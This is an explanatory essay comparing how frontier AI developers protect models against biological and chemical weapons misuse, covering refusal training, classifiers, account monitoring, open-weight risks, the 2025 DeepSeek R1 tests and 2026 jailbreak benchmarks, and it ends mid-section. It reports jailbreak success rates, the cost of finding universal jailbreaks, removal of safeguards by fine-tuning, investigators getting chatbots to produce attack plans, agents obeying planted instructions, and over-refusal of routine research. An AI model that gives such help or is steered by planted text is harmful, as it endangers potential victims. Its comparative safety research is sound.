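# Differences in catastrophic-misuse protection across frontier AI developers, and what they show about incentives

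## What misuse safeguards are and how developers release models

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models contain extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, which people use nearly always for ordinary purposes such as coursework, drug research, or understanding a blood test. A small part of the same knowledge could help someone who wants to kill on a large scale. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to help cause mass casualties or comparable damage, especially with biological or chemical weapons. A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving such help.

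How much a model would help an attacker is unsettled. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity group SecureBio, cites a randomized trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology-related laboratory work, though there were signs that they helped with individual steps. Models have improved since then, and Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its model Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find elsewhere.

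Developers differ widely in how well they guard against this danger. Marshall and colleagues tested models from ten of them: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Llama), xAI (Grok), the French company Mistral, and four Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba's Qwen team. Some 2026 documents name SpaceX instead of xAI because Elon Musk's rocket company bought xAI that February, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Musk merges SpaceX xAI ahead of potential IPO*. The merged AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Gizmodo (2026).

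These companies release models in two ways. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model has parameters, the numbers that training produces, that anyone can download, run and alter. For Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, the SecureBio test included only hosted models. It included open-weight models from Meta and the four Chinese developers, and both kinds from OpenAI.

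### One dangerous request, step by step

When a user asks a hosted model for help growing a dangerous pathogen, the first safeguard is the model's own refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour, including refusals, and then reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer, according to *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body.

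Many requests are hard to handle because they could come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training its models to refuse explicitly harmful requests. On dual-use subjects such as virology or genetic engineering, the models are trained to give the general public a high-level explanation but withhold step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting.

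Refusal training changes how a model behaves but leaves its knowledge in place, so a carefully written prompt, called a jailbreak, can sometimes still get an answer the model was trained to withhold. Developers therefore add classifiers, which are separate systems that screen requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. One classifier may block a dangerous question about a pathogen before the model replies, and another may block the reply if the question gets through.

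Classifiers work fairly well, and running them has quickly become cheaper. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%. The newer design has two stages. A probe that needs very little computing reads the model's internal activity during every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger classifier, which reads question and answer together. This adds about 1% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. All these figures come from Anthropic, which built the system, but if they are even roughly right, computing cost is no longer much of a reason to go without classifiers.

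After a block, the user often sees a plain refusal. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, describes a softer arrangement. When a classifier is triggered, an older, less capable Claude model answers instead of Fable 5, and the user is told about the switch.

Developers also monitor accounts over time, because a series of questions may look suspicious even if each one looks innocent. At OpenAI, a blocked answer triggers automated review and, where needed, human review. The company can suspend the account and, in egregious cases, may notify the police. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such monitoring is difficult because a legitimate researcher's habits can resemble an attacker's, and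 telling them apart requires looking closely at what users do.

If our user really is a virologist, the safeguards described so far get in the way, so the remaining layer lets developers vet certain researchers and loosen the safeguards for them. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks organizations for details about themselves and their planned work. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind*, the company also has a separate life-science model that it offers only to qualified customers. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive safeguards for biology. This layer is new. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still classed identity checks on users as experimental or proposed, and only refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs appeared in the published policies of every member firm. Marshall and colleagues note that vetting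 can fail because people share or fake credentials, and because confirming who someone is does not establish what they intend.

### What is left after a download

When a user downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private machine, the developer's classifiers do not run, and there is no account to suspend, log to review or application form to fill in. The model keeps its refusal training, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on targeted data can undo it.

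Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This safeguard applies before any request and is arguably the most likely to survive. But according to the Forum's brief, filtering can also remove useful biology, and a model may still develop a dangerous capability from harmless material. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of specialized biological models, ranks control over access as the most consequential layer because it determines whether a developer can enforce the later ones.

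### What a test can measure

Testers ask two questions about safeguards. The simpler one is whether the model declines a dangerous request put to it directly, and the share of such requests it declines is its refusal rate. For BioTIER, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions, of which a model should refuse 398 from the general public and answer 144. Marshall and colleagues asked each of 52 models every question ten times. They counted a refusal when the developer's filter blocked the exchange or when the reply lacked the substance of what the user had asked for. A substantive answer with warnings counted as an answer. They did not grade accuracy, so a model with a low refusal rate could be much less useful to an attacker than the rate suggests.

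Testers also check safeguards by red-teaming, which means trying to make the model do what the safeguards should prevent. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer. They worry most about a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. A weapons project involves many questions, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak does not have to defeat the safeguards again for each one.

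Testers define "universal" jailbreaks differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by the research group FAR.AI, calls a jailbreak universal when its attack success rate exceeds 75% in at least one of five areas, such as biology or explosives. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Anthropic researchers, uses a stricter definition that requires answers to all eight of its target questions, in detail comparable to what an unprotected model would give. The two teams' counts of universal jailbreaks therefore cannot be directly compared to rank models.

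A model's refusal rate also doesn't show how well it resists jailbreaks by a determined attacker, and the two measures can rank companies in opposite orders. BioTIER doesn't test jailbreaks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused fewer of its direct requests than xAI's Grok 4.20 did, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and several for two other Grok models, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5.

Both measures need to be read alongside a measure of over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests such as ordinary biology questions, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on both and be useless. BioTIER includes 144 benign questions for this purpose. Marshall and colleagues cite OR-Bench, an earlier benchmark of 32 models, which found that models that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more innocent ones. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*,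 tested AI agents on longer research tasks, 61 of them routine and 46 with a concealed hazard. The agents missed many of the hazards and also refused a significant share of the routine work. Refusal rates varied so much between providers that the team saw no consensus on how much research value is worth giving up for safety.

Scores of this kind can go out of date because developers can change a hosted model's safeguards without changing its name. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models some weeks after the first run, the refusal rates of three had moved by 12 percentage points or more. A score also applies only to the platform and access tier tested. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) observe in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms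 and tiers. They add that current tests mostly examine the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. These tests would therefore understate the protection at a company with mediocre refusals but excellent account monitoring.

### The documents developers publish

Outsiders learn about much of this only from the developers. A developer reports a model's safety tests in a system card, which some firms call a model card, published with the model. The developer may revise the card after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised it six days later, with a log of the changes. System cards have no fixed format. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. Under it, developers would disclose what each test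 covers, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biology at a model that could meaningfully assist novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. Its policy is not to release such a model until it is confident that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic's policy has a higher threshold, CB-2, for models that could help experts pursue novel biological weapons. Google DeepMind has an alert threshold below its critical one. Marshall and colleagues note that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical one; Google still added precautionary safeguards.

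A system card then reports where the new model falls. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for instance, gives the company's judgment of the model's chemical and biological abilities under its own policy, and explains that the two names refer to the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Each developer writes its own thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them, so two companies with equally capable models can have quite different obligations. A company without a framework has not set any such obligations for itself.

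### The missing customer

A business that buys an AI service to write software or answer customers' emails gets no noticeable benefit from a safeguard against biological weapons. Most victims of an attack would never have bought anything from the developer, so the people a safeguard protects are rarely the ones who pay for the model. Over-refusal, however, affects paying users immediately. When Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology questions going to a weaker model, AI researchers quickly objected, as pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported. Anthropic said it had known the block would frustrate legitimate users, and two months later it announced a change that cut these diversions by about 85% in its own testing. Trusted-access programs fit the same pattern, since they offer biologists the model with fewer safeguards. Because protection against mass-casualty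 misuse has no obvious paying customer and irritates some existing ones, one would expect every developer to do little about it on commercial grounds alone, but several do a great deal.

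## Tests of DeepSeek R1 in 2025

DeepSeek became the best-known example of a developer that did very little to prevent catastrophic misuse. In January 2025 the Chinese startup released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told a congressional committee in written answers that R1 temporarily cut the American lead over Chinese developers from 18 months to six (*Questions for the Record*, 2025).

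Several groups tested R1's safeguards within weeks of its release, and the US government published results in September. Most of the testers stood to gain from a bad result: one sells AI security products, another competes with DeepSeek, and the government saw itself as competing with China in technology. But their results consistently showed that R1, as released, refused very few harmful requests. It is less clear how much R1 differed from American models or how much of the evidence concerns weapons.

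### Cisco's fifty requests

Cisco, the networking company, published the first widely reported test on January 31, working with a team at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests in seven categories. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak that would get the model to comply. Software detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The researchers set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible so that others could reproduce the results. The assessment cost less than $50.

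The program had to find a way past R1's refusals for each of 50 harmful requests. It succeeded every time, for an attack success rate of 100%. Fortune (2025) slightly misdescribed the 50 requests as common jailbreak prompts.

The comparison with other models is more informative than the headline number. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the other five: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of requests that got an answer was 26% for o1 (in its preview version), 36% for Claude, 86% for GPT-4o and 96% for Llama. Llama answered 48 of the 50 requests, and R1 answered all 50. The test is weak evidence that Chinese models are uniquely unsafe, because an American model did almost as badly and a hosted OpenAI model was not far behind.

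Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation (training one model on another's output), may have compromised R1's safety mechanisms. The test couldn't establish this because the researchers had no version of R1 trained another way for comparison. Their results also gave evidence against part of the idea, since o1 is a reasoning model too and blocked most of the attacks.

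A more basic limit of the test is that few of the requests concerned catastrophic misuse. Chemical and biological harm is only one category in HarmBench, which also covers cybercrime, misinformation, harassment and other illegal activity. If the categories were of equal size, about seven of the 50 requests would have concerned chemical or biological harm. R1, Llama and GPT-4o appear to have done equally badly on those few. As with BioTIER, a success meant only that the model had answered, correctly or not. Cisco also had a product to sell, and its post recommended that businesses buy third-party guardrails and mentioned its own.

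### Anthropic's bioweapons questions

A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a test that did concern biological weapons, though only in an interview with Jordan Schneider on the ChinaTalk podcast. He said Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. DeepSeek's model, he said, "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had no blocks at all against producing such information.

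This answer conflates what a model knows with whether it refuses. A model could score badly because it has rare and dangerous knowledge, or because it answers every question, including those it gets wrong. Amodei's explanation suggests the second reason. He added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next. He advised DeepSeek to take the concern seriously before then.

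Anthropic did not publish the test, so in February 2025 outsiders had only Amodei's word for the result. He did not say how many questions the test had, what the models scored, which models did better or which DeepSeek model he meant. He also runs a rival company, and he spent much of the interview arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic had released a new defence against jailbreaks that same day. Competition probably doesn't explain the whole statement, since Amodei also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

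In March, Anthropic (2025) told the White House science office that R1 had answered "most" questions about turning biology into weapons, even when the wording was plainly malicious. This was milder than the earlier claim that R1 had no blocks whatsoever. The company added that R1 did not itself show capabilities directly relevant to national security. In the same submission, it used the episode to argue for more government testing and also asked for stricter chip controls. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta also used DeepSeek to support their own requests.

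In September, Clark gave Congress figures for R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek had released in May. Anthropic had asked the model 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization, all of which specialists had rated "concerning". R1-0528 refused four, while two models from Anthropic's Claude 4 series refused 13 and 12.

The DeepSeek model refused about a sixth of the questions and the Claude models about half. The set had only 24 questions, but the gap is wide enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The Claude figures are perhaps more surprising, because Representative Haley Stevens, whose question Clark was answering, had summarized his earlier testimony as claiming that American models like Claude consistently refuse such requests. By Anthropic's own count, the Claude models had answered 11 or 12 of the 24. There may be an innocent explanation. Some of the questions may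 have been ones a legitimate researcher could ask, or Anthropic may have tested its models without their classifiers, but Clark's answer doesn't settle either point. If Anthropic did leave the classifiers out, the figures compare only refusal training and understate how well Anthropic protected its hosted models.

Clark also repeated that neither version of R1 had capabilities that would create materially new national security risks. On Anthropic's biology tests, R1-0528 performed about as well as the original. The concern at this stage was what would happen if DeepSeek kept the same habits with a stronger model.

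### DeepSeek, or open weights in general?

R1 came from a different developer than Claude and o1, and it was the only one of the three that anyone could download. Either difference might explain the results, and the two would need different remedies.

In February 2025, FAR.AI, the research group behind the security leaderboard described earlier, reported in *Illusory Safety* that it could easily remove the safeguards of R1. It could also remove those of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, three models whose developers let customers train them further. Unlike Cisco and Anthropic, which had tested models as released, FAR.AI tested what safeguards remain after somebody alters the model, and R1 did not stand out on that measure.

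The best available comparison of models as released comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its evaluation, published on September 30, 2025, compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, many of them about ability and cost.

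In one part of its evaluation, CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a 2026 article by a former State Department official, describes these requests as seeking help with hacking and online scams, such as hijacking webcams or running romance frauds, so they did not concern biological weapons either. It adds that one DeepSeek model complied with every request. A model that assists with fraud this readily would probably assist with other harmful requests too. But the gap between DeepSeek's models and American ones may be a different size in biology. It could well be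 larger, because American developers put much of their effort there, though the results on Anthropic's 24 questions, which used no jailbreak as far as Clark described them, suggest it is smaller.

In the announcement's other security test, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider. That weakness endangers the person using the agent, so the result provides almost no evidence about safeguards against users who want to cause harm.

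How CAISI ran the models affects what the 94% and the 8% mean. It tested DeepSeek's models on downloaded weights rather than through the company's own service, according to Ticong (2025), *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. GPT-5 and Opus 4 cannot be downloaded. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes running the Chinese models on the agency's own servers and reaching the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, with the developers' classifiers switched on for the safeguard tests. If CAISI did the same in 2025, classifiers protected GPT-5 and Opus 4 but not the DeepSeek models. That setup would fairly represent what an attacker with a downloaded copy of R1 faces, but it may understate the protection in DeepSeek's own app. It would also make the American models look better for reasons unrelated to how any of the models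 were trained.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is an important comparison because, like R1, it runs without the developer's classifiers. NIST's announcement gives only one combined figure for the American models and does not list which of them took the jailbreak test. Ticong reports a range of 5 to 12% for American models. If gpt-oss was among them, it complied with at most about 12% of the requests, while every DeepSeek model complied with more than 90%. Open weights could not then explain the gap, which would come mostly from how the two companies trained their models. However, this is an inference from a range, and Eric Hartford disagrees with it outright. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he calls the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", though he offers no test results.

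Hartford also complains that CAISI left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral's, and argues that including them would have shown that weak safeguards are normal for such models. The complaint is reasonable, since Llama 3.1 complied with 48 of Cisco's 50 requests. A reference group that included Llama would probably have scored much worse than 8%, and the gap between countries would have looked smaller. If the inference about gpt-oss is right, comparing the two American models suggests that open-weight developers differ greatly in how much refusal training they do. DeepSeek was at the weak end, and Meta's 2024 model was close to it.

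CAISI describes its prompt-based results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them, because users can also alter the weights.

### A test with a political purpose

The government presented its evaluation in terms of national rivalry. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish the results. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the findings would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

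The timing also looks political, or at least bureaucratic. The former official writing in Just Security saw CAISI test R1 within a week of its January release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. If the aim had been to warn people who were downloading R1, the time to do so would have been the spring. By the end of September, according to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

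Hartford calls the whole report a political hit piece. He openly makes uncensored models, so he has his own stake. Some of his complaints don't concern safeguards, such as his objection to the suggestion that running R1 at home would send data to China. A more relevant complaint is that CAISI built some of its benchmarks privately, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests. But he accepts the central finding, writing that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones because DeepSeek spent less on safety training. The political framing is a reason to doubt the report's rhetoric and choice of comparisons, but not much reason to doubt that R1 was easy to misuse, since a hostile critic, a competitor, a security vendor and a government agency all agree that it was.

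### Why DeepSeek did so little

By the end of 2025, it was well established that R1 put up little resistance to harmful requests. The evidence on biological weapons was weaker, because the published numbers came from one competitor's test of 24 questions.

The tests recorded R1's answers, but they could not show what led DeepSeek to release a model that answered that way. Several explanations fit the results. The company may have cared little about misuse. It may have been short of money and staff, which is Hartford's explanation when he calls the jailbreak finding "a resource issue". It may have judged, as Amodei did, that R1 was too weak to help anyone build a weapon. Or it may have expected people who download open models to prefer one that refuses less.

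In testimony to the same congressional committee in June, Clark (2025) said that when Anthropic studied systems from companies like DeepSeek, the main intervention it saw signs of was making them conform to Communist Party doctrine. Clark was arguing for American leadership in AI and so had an incentive to say this, but the government's tests support the observation. In a later evaluation of a model from Moonshot, CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek evidently could train a model to withhold answers, and did so on political topics.

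That makes it hard to believe that DeepSeek lacked the technical ability to make R1 refuse requests about weapons. Huawei and Zhejiang University later produced a modified version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong. If the claim is even partly true, outsiders added much of the protection that DeepSeek had left out.

Political censorship is weaker evidence that the company was indifferent to weapons. Hartford points out that Chinese developers are subject to censorship laws. A small company that does what the law requires and postpones everything else might be indifferent to bioweapons, or it might be busy. Ignorance became a less plausible excuse as the year went on. Cisco's result and Amodei's public advice came in the first weeks after R1's release. R1-0528, released in May, still responded to 94% of CAISI's malicious requests, and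 V3.1, released in August, did worse.

If DeepSeek had stated what it wanted its models to refuse, outsiders could have distinguished a failed safeguard from one the company never attempted. In September, Clark told Congress that DeepSeek had published no safety framework and had not publicly committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities. The company did publish some safety tests of R1 that month.

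## How far protection differed between developers in 2026

The 2025 tests compared DeepSeek with a few American models, and only Anthropic's small test dealt specifically with biological weapons. In 2026 several groups published wider comparisons, some entirely about weapons. They found very large differences between the best and worst protected models. The ranking of the companies in between, especially xAI, depends on the test.

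### Direct questions about biology

SecureBio's BioTIER gives the most detailed public picture for biology. For 249 of its 398 hazardous questions, Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers keep the underlying knowledge out of training data and also have their models refuse to answer. The other 149 concern dual-use research, which they would make available to vetted scientists but not to the general public. Some questions are direct and others are embedded in long research scenarios, and the tone varies from academic to casual, so a model that only reacts to alarming words should do badly.

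The team ran the models at their highest public reasoning settings. Three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic graded the replies by majority vote and agreed about 96% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous questions and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. The table gives each developer's best result from the first round of testing.

| Developer | Best-scoring model | Hazardous questions refused |
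|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 80.2% |
| OpenAI | o3-pro | 76.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.3% |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.2 | 33.4% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 397B and Qwen3.7 Max | 30% to 33% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | under 30% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | under 30% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | under 30% |
| Mistral | Large 3, Medium 3.1 and Medium 3.5 | 9% to 10% |

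Eight versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and Sonnet refused more than 90% of the questions, and no other company's model exceeded 90%. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%. Anthropic's strictest models also refused harmless questions most often.

xAI came second. Grok 4.20 refused more than any OpenAI model, including GPT-5 at 73.4%, though it dropped to 68.0% when the team repeated the test in July. The best open-weight model was OpenAI's larger gpt-oss, at 47.1%. That is a little better than Google's hosted Gemini 3.1 Pro did in its first run, and several times better than anything from Mistral.

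Even the strictest models shared a gap. On one theme, which SecureBio keeps anonymous for safety, most of the 52 models answered every question. The four best Claude models answered up to 83% of its questions, and the theme accounted for over 40% of all their failures. Developers may not have thought of the topic as dangerous, since a gap shared this widely probably isn't due to any one company's carelessness. If so, a published benchmark is an easy way to close the gap.

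### Shopping for a permissive model

FAR.AI's July announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". The idea is that someone who gets a refusal from Claude can try another model. BioTIER offers a way to check how much switching would help.

Marshall and colleagues counted how many of the 398 hazardous questions at least one model in a group would answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379, or 95.2%. This is slightly more than its average refusal rate implies, because the team counted a question as refused only if the model declined it in at least seven of ten runs. Adding a second permissive model brought the total to 384, and six models together reached the maximum of 388, because all 52 models refused the other ten questions.

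Someone who starts with the most permissive model therefore gains almost nothing by trying others. How strict the other developers are hardly changes which of these questions at least one model will answer.

DeepSeek-V3.1 came out in August 2025 and is weaker than the leading models of 2026, which may affect the quality of its answers. BioTIER did not grade accuracy, so the 95.2% is best read as an upper limit on how much useful help the model gives.

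The team also combined the July results for GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of them strong hosted models. About 60% of the hazardous questions got an answer from at least one of them. Claude answered none that the other three didn't. Adding Grok and Gemini to GPT-5.5 raised the number of answered questions by only 9.3%. Without a jailbreak, an attacker who needs a top model would still be refused on roughly two questions in five. So FAR.AI's slogan holds if the weakest model is good enough for the attacker's purpose. Marshall and colleagues expect that condition to become easier to meet, because open-weight models trail the leaders but keep improving.

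### The price of a universal jailbreak

In the week of July 13, 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested how well one flagship model each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI resisted jailbreaks under the same conditions. The tests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. On each model, they tried 1,000 jailbreaks that a program had assembled at random from a common pool of parts, then 500 that experts had assembled from the same pool. They counted the jailbreaks that were universal in at least one area.

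| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random tries | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert tries | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |

An attacker trying at random would spend around $58 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok. About one random try in 16 produced one for Grok, and about one in 56 did for Gemini.

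The $58 figure is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so it is too low for a beginner who would have to build one. It is probably too high for an expert. More than three quarters of the expert-built jailbreaks were universal against Grok, and nearly half were universal against Gemini, so a skilled person might need only a try or two. The figure is therefore useful for comparing models, but not as the price of an attack.

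No tries succeeded against Claude or GPT, so there was no average to calculate. A thousand failures show that universal jailbreaks must be rare among tries of this kind, but not that none exist. As a rule of thumb, if 1,000 independent tries all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would succeed in the long run. An attacker would then need more than 330 tries on average, and multiplying that number by the cost of a try gives a minimum expected cost. FAR.AI's calculation is more elaborate, partly because some random jailbreaks nearly duplicate each other.

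The real cost could be anything above that minimum, or infinite if nothing in the pool works. Timm and colleagues report that the cost varies more than a hundredfold between frontier models. With Grok at $58, that would put the lower bound for at least one of the two unbroken models above $5,800. A longer search that also failed would raise this bound without any change to the model, so the bound is not an estimate of what a Claude or GPT jailbreak costs.

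The team reports that other ways of estimating the costs change the dollar amounts but not the order of the models. More importantly, it tested only fairly simple jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources, and left out stronger methods that adjust to a model's responses. The zeros therefore show resistance only to cheap and common attacks. Grok and Gemini failed against these attacks, and Timm and colleagues say that defences other developers already use and have described publicly could have prevented those failures.

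### One attempt or many

FAR.AI tested four models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, covers 54, with separate tests for chemical and biological weapons. It reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks run over one message or several.

Among the newest models, the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 2.9% of biological misuse attempts and 1.4% of chemical ones. GPT-6.2 Sol did slightly worse, at 3.3% and 2.3%. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 6.2% and 5.7%, about twice Astra's in biology and four times Astra's in chemistry.

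Attackers can try more than once, which raises their chance of success above these small percentages. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone would be more likely than not to break Astra's biological safeguards within 24 tries and Neon's within 11. Real attempts are not independent, and skill matters a great deal. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to a range of models, and only about a quarter of the participants ever achieved a break. Still, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found chemical and biological safeguards weaker under sustained pressure. A single break, however, gives the attacker much less than a universal jailbreak does.

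Gray Swan has ties to the industry it grades. According to Faisal, it funds its own public tests but sells private evaluations to AI developers. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* lists Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan founder, as a member of OpenAI's board. Gray Swan also has good reason to keep its test questions private, since developers might otherwise train on them, but this means outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The results may still be right, and FAR.AI's leaderboard also put OpenAI ahead of Google.

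Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared attacks that use a single message with attacks that continue through a conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar attack success rates on single messages, at 2.19% and 2.74%, but in longer conversations the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. The rate for one version of Grok 4.1 rose by more than 54 percentage points, while Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversation than on single messages. The two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, so the single-message results alone would have given a buyer little idea which models would resist attacks in a long conversation.

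The newest comparison is harder to use for judging protection against weapons misuse. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on December 1 that combines five tests into one score. One of the tests is Artificial Analysis' own and uses common jailbreak methods. The score rewards models for refusing harmful requests and, with less weight, for answering similar harmless ones. Because the index covers cyberattacks, self-harm and child safety as well as weapons, a developer could rank well with mediocre protection against biological misuse.

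Artificial Analysis also tests hosted models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models on local machines without classifiers. Its scores for open-weight models may therefore understate the protection in their developers' own apps, as with CAISI's tests of DeepSeek.

### Government investigators and four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as ordinary users of the four most popular chatbots: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced plans a malicious person could use. Two helped plan a bombing intended to kill many people, and two helped plan an attack on the electrical grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours to produce.

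Each chatbot refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got around these safeguards every time with common methods. In a step with no equivalent in the other tests here, they then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them sufficient to prepare and carry out an attack.

These results provide very little evidence about which company best protects its users' potential victims. GAO randomly assigned each chatbot a single scenario and published the results under letters instead of names. None of the scenarios tested involved biological or chemical weapons. All four attempts succeeded, so the results could not rank the companies even if the names were public.

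The GAO result is compatible with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak for the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, or for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, whereas GAO needed only one plan from each chatbot, and a person could spend hours getting it. A model that resists every low-effort universal jailbreak can still give a patient user one dangerous answer. FAR.AI's five areas also did not include physical attacks on the grid, and the two chatbots that helped with the bombing could have been Grok and Gemini rather than Anthropic or OpenAI models.

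### Why Grok and GPT-5.5 change places

BioTIER's and FAR.AI's results differ most on xAI and OpenAI. Grok 4.20 did better than GPT-5.5 in both rounds of BioTIER, but FAR.AI found other Grok models far easier to jailbreak.

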